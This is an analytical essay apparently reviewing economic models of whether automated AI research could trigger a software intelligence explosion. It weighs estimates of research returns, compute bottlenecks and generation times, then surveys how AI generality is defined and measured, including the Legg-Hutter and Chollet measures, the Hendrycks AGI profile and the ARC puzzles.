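Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates the threshold with AI researchers who write papers. A single AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the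 two AIs finish in a month and a half, so progress speeds up. The work gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if each doubling needs more than twice as many papers as the last.

### How long ten doublings take

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The time they take depends on r, λ and how long the first doubling takes. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, or 0.84 times as long if λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5. At that rate, if the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 10 and the tenth about two and a half.

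| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings if the first takes 12 months | Ten doublings if the first takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.84 | 62 months | 5.2 months |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 120 months | 10 months |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 295 months | 24.6 months |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 90 months | 7.5 months |

Whether growth accelerates does not determine how sudden it is. With r at 1.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, growth accelerates throughout but takes about five years to reach a thousandfold gain. With r at 0.75 and a first doubling of one month, growth slows from the start, yet the software is 64 times as efficient in under ten months. Someone preparing for one of these would probably worry more about the second, even though it isn't strictly an explosion. The bottom row also shows that r alone does not set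 how quickly growth accelerates. If crowding is severe and ideas get harder to find only slowly, r can still be 1.5, but doubling times shorten much more gradually.

The starting speed is therefore as important as r, and nobody has observed it, because AI does not yet do all the research. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months and guesses that full automation would cut this to a month or two. It bases the guess on how many copies of the AI could run at once. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that the same chips can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expects that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first AI able to do a researcher's whole job might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do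 the work of only a few thousand people, and the first doubling could take much longer than a month.

Forethought also calculates how fast software would improve if the first doubling took one month and there were no crowding. With r at 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year, and progress then slows markedly. Leading systems now gain very roughly that much in a year from better software, more chips and higher spending combined. With r at 3, the next three doublings take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days.

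### Estimating r

To judge whether r > 1 before full automation, Forethought estimates r from past data, comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. For example, if software efficiency doubled three times while cumulative research doubled twice, r was 1.5.

The most relevant figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The efficiency of programs that recognise images doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch measured research by the number of researchers in the field, and its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates elsewhere were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data a program needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of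 logic puzzle. Forethought gives a cruder estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, based on the median class of algorithm improving by about 28 per cent a year on large problems while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year.

Forethought then adjusts its estimate of r upward for two reasons. First, companies improve a model after its main training, for example by giving it tools or further practice, and these gains multiply those from better training. Second, models acquire abilities that their predecessors lacked, which measures of efficiency don't capture. Forethought thinks each could raise r by up to a factor of two, and its best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

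However, computing power grew rapidly over the period these data cover. Researchers could run more and larger experiments every year, and each increase in scale may have made new discoveries easy. The amount of hardware stays fixed in the software loop, so Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2.

This range is consistent with growth either accelerating or fading, and it depends on adjustments that are judgements rather than measurements. The number of researchers is also an uncertain measure of research, since their average ability may have changed as the field grew. Epoch's figures for images concern the computing power needed to train a program, whereas the number of AI workers depends on the power needed to run one. Forethought concludes that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant and people do nothing to prevent it. The data seem to support the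 weaker claim that an r above 1 is a realistic possibility.

No positive value of r can last for ever, because there must be a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do. At that limit r is zero, since more research would not help. Forethought sees no reason for the limit to lie just above the human level, since humans were simply the first species on Earth clever enough to do science.

### Whether copies crowd each other

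All of these estimates are based on human researchers, who differ from one another in training and ideas. Copies of one model may differ much less, as critics of the Ava example argued. If so, λ is lower for AI than for people, and the historical estimates of r are too high.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that current experiments support this. Running more agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) gets through many problems faster, but it helps much less with problems that are too hard for one agent, where the gains diminish very fast and may stop altogether. Naam finds that studies predicting an explosion assume far larger gains from parallel work than experiments have shown. He also warns that there is little data and that the gains may depend on how machine learning problems divide up.

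But a company can sometimes use an efficiency improvement to make each copy think faster instead of running more copies. A researcher who thinks twice as fast does not duplicate anyone else's work. Forethought mentions AI systems that do a month's thinking in a day. Such speed would keep λ closer to 1, as long as the researcher doesn't have to wait for experimental results.

### Whether labour can replace computing power

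AI research uses chips for experiments as well as for thinking, so the copies may have to wait their turn to use them. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another, in this case how far careful thought can make up for fewer experiments.

Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and a company then gets a hundred times as much labour but no more computing power for experiments. Its effective research effort rises about thirtyfold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it does not quite double, and no amount of extra labour would make it double.

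Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add this to the growth model. When σ is above 1, an explosion still requires λ to exceed β. When σ is exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's importance in research. If labour and compute are equally important, the λ of 0.75 in the example above has an effective value of 0.375. That is less than the β of 0.5, so growth fades, and ten doublings, the first taking 12 months, take about 183 months instead of 62. When σ is below 1, the shortage of experiments caps research effort. An explosion then requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

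To estimate σ, they looked at how AI companies respond when prices change. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily replace researchers with computing power, it should shift its mix strongly towards computing power. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, the mix should hardly change. They had 27 observations, each of one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

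In the baseline version, the two inputs are labour and computing power. The estimated σ is 2.58, which means that each can readily replace the other. The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models of the day. As those models have grown, each experiment has needed more computing power, so experiments have become more expensive even though computing power has become cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

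Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing power the companies devote to research. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which is a poor basis for estimating the effect of that number. They also estimated many of the wages, and the staff numbers include people who do no research.

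The disagreement between the two versions is more useful than the numbers because it shows what we would need to know. Forethought argues that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu reply, in effect, that the leading models improve at the same rate. If software becomes ten times as efficient, an experiment of a given quality needs a tenth of the compute, but the leading models also become ten times better, so the number of experiments the chips can run at that level stays the same.

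Forethought answers that researchers can learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed advantage of this kind gives a single, lasting increase in research productivity and does not change the condition for an explosion. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to large ones, or turn to improvements that need few large experiments, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. Nobody seems to know how much progress either approach would allow.

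### Three verdicts and what drives them

In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If "strength" corresponds to r, his estimate puts r at about 0.1 to 0.2, well below the bottom of Forethought's range. With r at 0.2 and no crowding, if the first doubling took one month, the second would take 16 months.

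For his estimate, Naam assumes that the diminishing returns in today's data will persist once AI does all the research. He also relies on company records showing how little research AI can now do without help, but those records are evidence about when full automation will arrive, not how strong the self-improvement loop would be afterwards. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and says that a conceptual breakthrough could change the outlook.

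The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They estimate an economic model and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their argument assumes that the past relation between spending and progress is a guide to the software loop.

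This argument has two weaknesses. First, the fact that ideas get harder to find shows only that β is positive, which nearly everyone in this debate accepts. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether β is greater than λ. In Forethought's accelerating example, each doubling took 50 per cent more papers than the last, but progress sped up because the workforce had doubled. Second, much of what AI companies spend goes on chips. If costs are rising because progress needs ever more computing power, that is evidence that labour cannot easily replace computing power, which is perhaps the stronger objection to an intelligence explosion. If companies bought the chips mainly because that was the quickest way to make progress, the rising cost is weaker evidence of what they could do without them.

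METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of leading AI systems, introduces a paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. The paper works through simple models of how AI may speed up AI research, and METR wants to learn from them whether to expect an acceleration. METR notes that definitions of recursive self-improvement range from any feedback between a model's abilities and the making of better models to feedback above a certain strength. In the standard model, any useful AI labour meets the broad definition, whatever the value of r, but a definition that requires acceleration is met only if r exceeds 1. People who agree on every number in the model could therefore still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they define it differently.

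Nathan Lambert's position in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) fits the broad definition. He argues that self-improvement is real and will bring a year or more of rapid progress, but that it won't lead to a fast takeoff.

### Generation time

The standard model treats growth as continuous, as if every slight improvement in the software immediately sped up the search for the next. If r is greater than 1, A then becomes infinite at a definite date. Nobody expects this to happen in reality, and Ord shows that even the mathematical result depends on ignoring how long each round of improvement takes.

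He compares the loop to a microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker. The howl seems to rise smoothly, but if the two were 30 metres apart, the volume would go up in steps of about a tenth of a second, which is the time the sound needs to cross the gap. In AI development this generation time can be months, so the steps matter much more. Ord proves that growth reaches a vertical asymptote (the point where the curve becomes vertical) if and only if two conditions hold:

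1. The generation times of all the rounds, continued for ever, add up to a finite total.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Growth has an asymptote only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. If the rounds last 1 month, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote, however large the gains from each round. If they last 1 month, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, the total is two months, and there is an asymptote even if every round adds the same small amount.

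Growth can still be faster than exponential when the generation time is fixed. Suppose software starts at level 1 and each three-month round adds the square of its current level. The continuous version of this model reaches infinity after three months. With discrete rounds, the software goes from 1 to 2, then 6, then 42, and reaches 1,806 after a year. Ord's theorem therefore removes the standard model's asymptote without ruling out a sudden explosion.

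Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the instructions and tools around a model can take seconds, but he expects the gains to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. Designing a better main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. If there is a minimum generation time and each round improves the software by a fixed percentage, growth settles into a steady exponential. Ord finds it plausible that progress will begin at human speed, accelerate while automation shortens the rounds, continue at a fast but constant rate, and level off as it approaches some limit.

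Forethought thinks training time would delay an intelligence explosion but probably not prevent it. If better software makes training 30 times more efficient, a company can shorten the training run by a factor of three and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. Each run could then be shorter than the last, as long as computing is what takes the time.

Ord also warns that one cannot tell from a finite stretch of growth whether it will end in an explosion, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that METR has since found Anthropic to be improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but the pace could double whether or not an explosion follows.

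### Where bodies enter the model

The standard equation has no term for a body, but a need for physical experience would appear in it as a minimum generation time. Suppose each generation requires three months of real-world trials, perhaps with robots, and doubles efficiency. Ten doublings would then take at least 30 months, however fast the machines compute.

The effect of the trials depends on how fast the loop would run without them. With r at 1.5 and a first doubling of one month, ten doublings would take just over five months without trials. The trials make the process about six times slower, which prevents a sudden explosion. With the same r and a first doubling of 12 months, only the tenth doubling would take less than three months without trials. If the trials can run alongside the other research, they add about two weeks to a process that already takes more than five years. The objection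 from bodies is therefore strongest against a sudden explosion, which is the scenario it is meant to rule out, and makes little difference to slower scenarios.

The figure of 30 months also depends on getting only one doubling from each round. If a company learned enough from each round for four doublings, it would need only three rounds, or nine months. It can run many robots at once, which doesn't shorten a three-month trial but may increase how much it learns from each round.

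Simulation could remove the three-month minimum for some skills, though that minimum would still apply to anything the simulation leaves out. AlphaZero, for example, mastered chess in four hours of training, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

Physical trials might also matter in the way computing power does. If careful reasoning can largely replace them, a shortage of trials will slow research without limiting it. If reasoning and trials are needed in fixed proportions, the trials put a ceiling on progress, just as computing power does when σ is below 1. The sceptic's claim that intelligence depends on bodies could be restated as a claim that σ is low, but it would have to be low for research on AI software in particular. Learning to carry a tray may well require practice with real trays, but it doesn't follow that finding a more efficient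 training method requires physical trials.

### What the growing quantity measures

A thousandfold increase in efficiency need not make AI good at everything. Ord points out that some measures can rise without limit while others hardly move. For instance, a machine's average time between failures goes to infinity when its reliability reaches 100 per cent. The curve looks explosive even though the machine has only stopped making mistakes at one kind of task.

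He also raises the possibility that even unlimited computing power would not bring success in the fields that concern Reed, where no algorithm can score the results. AI could then still lag behind people in some respects after the software loop had run its course.

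## How generality is defined and tested, and how current systems score

The premise that current AI is specialised is hard to test without a definition of generality. Researchers have proposed several measures, some based on breadth of skill and others on how efficiently a system learns.

### Reward across all possible environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess.

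The full measure adds up an agent's expected reward over every environment that a computer program can describe:

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, which cannot exceed 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 20. This weighting favours agents that prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8, for example, expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers gives 58.

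IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores badly on this measure. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward. The learner repeats the best action nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in a vast number of environments.

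The formula contains no term for a body. Observations and actions pass through a general channel, which could be a robot's cameras and arms or a text interface. A body would therefore raise an agent's score only if it helped the agent earn more reward.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two further objections. First, the length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable choice of machine. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 20 bits could change that weight by a factor of about a million. Second, almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that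 take fewer, so the ability to run a hospital would hardly affect the score.

Legg and Hutter later co-wrote the Google DeepMind report with Genewein and colleagues, which uses the measure as a guide, not a literal test. The report suggests restricting the measure to tasks of present or future human interest. That would deal with the hospital problem, but someone would have to choose the tasks. The report also notes that the fair comparison for an ideal learner is the whole method for training a language model, because a finished model has already done most of its learning.

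### Efficiency in learning

Two years after his essay against an intelligence explosion, François Chollet published *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. For example, if an engineer studies a puzzle from an IQ test and writes a program that solves it, the solution reflects the engineer's intelligence rather than the program's.

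Developers can also buy skill with data. Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored. Given unlimited practice, such a table could master any video game, but it would be no better at learning the next one. His measure therefore divides what a system achieves by the information it needed to get there:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected (generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))]

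A task's value depends on what we care about. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before training, and experience is the relevant new information it received during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing once we have the untrained system and the simplest program that fits the training examples.

For example, suppose a learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both examples, but it fails if −0.1 is also "true". A learner that stored both examples and gave each new number the label of the nearest one would get −0.1 right. Tasks like this have some generalisation difficulty, because the simplest rule that fits past examples fails on new ones.

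As an invented example, suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.4 and the second only 0.15, their ratios of difficulty to priors plus experience are 1 and 2, so the second is twice as intelligent at that task. Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly, because he defines all the quantities by the lengths of shortest programs.

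He proposes comparing people and machines on tasks that require only the knowledge people seem to be born with. This includes a grasp of small numbers and basic geometry, and the assumptions that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals. He leaves out reflexes such as grasping, which he considers too specific to matter unless someone wants to build an artificial human body. The body matters less here than in his earlier example of a human brain failing in an octopus's body. The assumptions he keeps came from evolution in a physical world, but a machine could have them without a human body.

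### Human abilities and benchmark scores

A more practical approach is to give machines the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on human test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as working memory, and many narrower ones. The paper scores ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total.

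The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes no attempt to list the components of intelligence. It combines whatever benchmarks, or standard tests, AI models have taken into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model behind it. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, which we can write as:

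Score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If α is 1, it scores about 88 per cent when its capability is two units above the difficulty and about 12 per cent when it is two units below. Fitting the curves together puts all models and benchmarks on the same scale, so two models can be compared even if they have never taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests they took. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes the index as a standard application of item response theory, the branch of statistics that estimates a person's ability and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers.

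Because of the curve's shape, each extra point on the index multiplies the odds of success on any one benchmark by the same factor, as a fixed number of Elo points does in chess. Steady growth on the index is therefore exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers's warning about logarithmic scales applies here, so a straight line on a graph of the ECI neither proves nor disproves an explosion.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that a single number cannot really capture a model's capabilities. The index also measures only benchmark performance and does not adjust for how much training a model needed.

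### Two systems that change places

The Clerk, a hypothetical system, has been trained on every kind of question in the existing benchmarks and answers nearly all of them correctly, but it cannot learn anything more. A second hypothetical system, the Apprentice, has almost no knowledge, but it can learn a new game or trade from a handful of examples and remember it.

The Clerk scores far higher than the Apprentice on the ECI. It is also far ahead on the human profile, with 80 per cent, if it gets full marks for eight abilities and nothing for reasoning about new problems or storing new memories. The Apprentice might score 40 per cent, with full marks for those two abilities, working memory and speed, and nothing for the rest. The Apprentice ranks higher on Chollet's measure, because it achieves so much more with so little information. It probably ranks higher on Legg and Hutter's measure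 too, since it can adapt to a huge number of simple environments that the Clerk has never practised.

It isn't obvious whether the Clerk or the Apprentice would be more useful for improving AI. The Clerk could write and test a great deal of code, as long as the work resembled its practice. But research keeps producing unfamiliar problems, and eventually someone else would have to solve one and train a new Clerk on the answer. If that step were fast and cheap, a series of Clerks could make progress that no single Clerk could. If it took months, the Apprentice would be more likely to bring about a fast transition.

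### Whether people are general

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues argue that people are specialists. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the reverse. They also question whether Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess, because he is judged against other people and it is not particularly hard to write a program that beats him.

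Chollet gives similar examples. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. They can solve shape-fitting puzzles in two dimensions, but they struggle in three and can hardly begin in four.

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disputed LeCun's view that human intelligence is not general. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he argued that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every possible environment. Hassabis wrote that a brain with enough time, memory and data can learn anything a computer can compute, so brains are "in fact extremely general". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory. They argue that under real limits people can handle only a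 tiny part of all possible problems, and that people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

Hassabis and LeCun disagree less than they seem to, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn in principle and LeCun is describing what it can learn in a lifetime. The number of possible problems is also a strange standard, since most of them interest nobody. Chollet's comparison with physical fitness is more useful. Human abilities extend well beyond the conditions that produced them, but they still have limits. Human bodies evolved to run on the African savannah, and people can also climb Everest and play basketball, but their bodies are not fit for the surface of Venus.

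The sceptical argument that AI is too specialised for an intelligence explosion faces a difficulty whether people are general or specialised. If people are general even though no one is competent at everything, then uneven AI systems might be general too. If people are specialists, then specialists invented computers and AI, so showing that AI is also specialised isn't enough to rule out an explosion.

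Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different target, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns. They expect specialised systems to do best, and think that protein folding and laundry, for example, should be left to separate systems. Their reason is that a single system can have too little capacity for many skills, so training it on one task can make it worse at another.

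This prediction is hard to test because Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad model could match the specialists if it contains specialised parts. They treat existing models that route different inputs to different parts of the network as confirmation of their view, so it is difficult to say what result would count against it.

Speed of learning also differs from Chollet's efficiency. A robot that needs to fall over 10,000 times before it can walk may learn in minutes in a fast simulation, but it would take weeks on a real floor. Faster computers speed up its learning without making it more efficient, because it still needs the same number of falls. If bodies and real environments matter to intelligence, efficiency is the more informative measure, because it indicates how much slow physical experience a machine would need.

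### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel doubt that we can rank minds on one scale. They imagine dividing all thinking into types of task, giving each a weight and combining the results. One such model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about equally plausible, would give it a very different score. They see no principled way to choose between them, because there is no definitive list of goals and environments.

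They point out that this affects the idea of an intelligence explosion. A graph of an explosion plots intelligence against time. If minds cannot be ranked from less to more intelligent, whatever is growing exponentially on that graph isn't intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject the idea that AI will progress from narrow ability to the human level and then beyond it. They expect "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some tasks with failures that few people would make. For example, a program may completely mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to see. Critics often conclude that the program never grasped the concept, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments which suggest that such programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. They compare the errors to the mistakes people make when they see optical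 illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

Their argument is convincing about close comparisons, such as whether a given chatbot is more intelligent than a given lawyer. It has less force where one system is better at almost everything. If a new model beats its predecessor on every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. An explosion could consist of a series of such improvements. Even then, no one could say that the last model was a thousand times as intelligent as the first, but people worried about the outcome might not care. The economic models that Ord discusses avoid this problem by tracking efficiency instead.

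Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a single number loses a great deal of information when different abilities are only weakly correlated. Researchers can measure those correlations in AI models.

### One factor behind many test scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as tests of patterns. Psychologists call the statistical factor behind these correlations g, for general intelligence. Factor analysis finds the factors that best account for a table of scores, and several groups have applied it or closely related methods to AI models.

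Three papers from 2026 report evidence of something like a general factor in AI benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* examined 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* attributes almost 70 per cent to a single factor, though up to three factors were stronger than chance would produce. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes an earlier study that found an "Artificial General Ability" factor behind 65.6 per cent of the variation, and a second factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

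*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest figure, 90 per cent, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also found that scores on a programming test barely correlated with scores on a test of difficult general knowledge (0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation). So even when a common factor dominates, some abilities may not predict others.

These results count against the idea that AI models are a collection of separate specialists. If better programming came at the expense of mathematics or reading, scores in these areas would be weakly or negatively correlated. The results also explain why the ECI works reasonably well as a summary, even though its central assumption is false.

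But a common factor across models does not show that each model has a general ability, because the factor may largely reflect how much computing power and data went into each. If a school gave spelling, arithmetic and jumping tests to children aged from three to fifteen, the scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. It would be a mistake to infer a special faculty for spelling and jumping. A sample of AI models is likely to include small old ones and large new ones, which differ in much the same way.

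Shared training data is another plausible but unproven cause. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which might make their strengths and weaknesses similar. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) asserts that the factor in language models comes from correlated data, the design of the models and quirks of the tests, and has nothing in common with human g. It presents this as a theorem but offers no experiment that separates the three causes. A proper test of the role of shared data would compare models of similar size and date that had learned from very different data.

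The choice of tests also matters. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* warns that many popular benchmarks measure largely the same thing. Ten written exams would produce a strong common factor in people too, but that factor would be little help in predicting whether they could ride a bicycle.

### Where the profiles are weakest

Scoring abilities separately shows differences between them that a single factor does not. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), out of 10 on each ability.

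| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Neither total describes the newest systems, which are considerably more capable than GPT-5. The total more than doubled in two years, with the largest gains in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, but memory hardly improved. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new information, which covers tasks such as remembering the gist of a film after a delay or applying a user's correction in later conversations without a reminder.

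This weakness matters to the developmental objection because a system that cannot store new experience, with or without a body, cannot build each stage of learning on the last as a child does. Companies can partly compensate by giving a model files for notes, but Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying ability, not workarounds. This distinction may matter less for an explosion than for the definition of AGI, because a series of models can accumulate knowledge by the memetic route even if no single model remembers much.

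The total also depends on scoring choices that have little to do with the systems' abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the profile because its weights, test conditions and method of combining scores are all discretionary. On knowledge, language and mathematics alone, GPT-5 would get 29 points out of 30, or about 97 per cent. If the ten scores were multiplied together, on the grounds that a mind needs all of these abilities, it would get zero. Neither alternative is clearly less reasonable than the simple sum, which is roughly what Chilson and Schwitzgebel would predict.

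### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure learning efficiency more directly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use no language and are meant to require only the basic knowledge of objects, numbers and space that people share, so encyclopaedic knowledge does not help a model solve them.

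For several years, these puzzles were very hard for AI systems. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that reasoning models now score close to the maximum on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, which has prompted follow-up tests such as ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. But a correct answer may not mean that a model has acquired the rule as a skill, so *PotARCin* examines whether the model can reuse the rule in closely related problems. For example, a person who has learned to reflect a shape in a vertical line should have no trouble reflecting a larger one. *PotARCin* also notes that ARC tests learning within a single puzzle, not lasting learning. A model could therefore score very well on ARC and still score zero for long-term memory in the human profile.

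A high score on ARC-AGI-1 also does not show efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because the score does not adjust for what the model learned before the test. A company could, for example, generate many similar puzzles and train its models on them. Even so, reasoning models have nearly mastered a test on which AI systems had done poorly for several years. Arguments that rely on a current weakness of this kind may soon fail.

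### How well "specialised" still fits

Some AI systems are narrow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a self-driving car cannot suggest a chess move even if someone holds the board in front of its camera. Leading language models are more accurately described as uneven than narrow. GPT-5 scored points for nine of the ten abilities in the human profile, and it could solve equations, write a story and describe a photograph. Genewein and colleagues judge that current models are already superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough".

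The second part of the definition of a specialised system, that little of its competence transfers to other tasks, is much harder to judge. When a model has trained on a large share of everything people have written, almost any question resembles something in its training, so a good answer may reflect transfer or merely practice. The rise in ARC-AGI-1 scores is probably the best evidence here that models can handle new situations, although practice on similar puzzles may explain part of it. The near-zero correlation between programming and general knowledge is evidence against transfer, but it comes from a small sample.

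A sceptic can therefore defend a weaker version of the first premise: today's systems are broad within digital work, particularly where there is plenty of text and someone can check the answers, but they are weak at learning that lasts. This is a real limitation, but AI research is mostly digital work with plenty of text, so the weaker premise does less to rule out an explosion driven by software.

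The tests also measure very little physical ability, largely by design. The Hendrycks profile is based on a list of human abilities that includes touch, smell, the sense of one's own movement and physical coordination, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the profile leaves out six physical or sensory abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues say they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the opposite choice and gives sensorimotor ability half of its score for generality. A system that scored 57 per cent on the cognitive half and zero on the physical half would score 28.5 per cent overall.

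Both scoring methods treat physical skill as a separate ability that can be included or left out. But the claim that intelligence depends on bodies is that reasoning and language develop out of sensing and moving. Scores cannot confirm or refute this, however the abilities are weighted, because they measure what a system can do without showing what it needed in order to learn it.

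## What experiments on animals and children show about bodies and development

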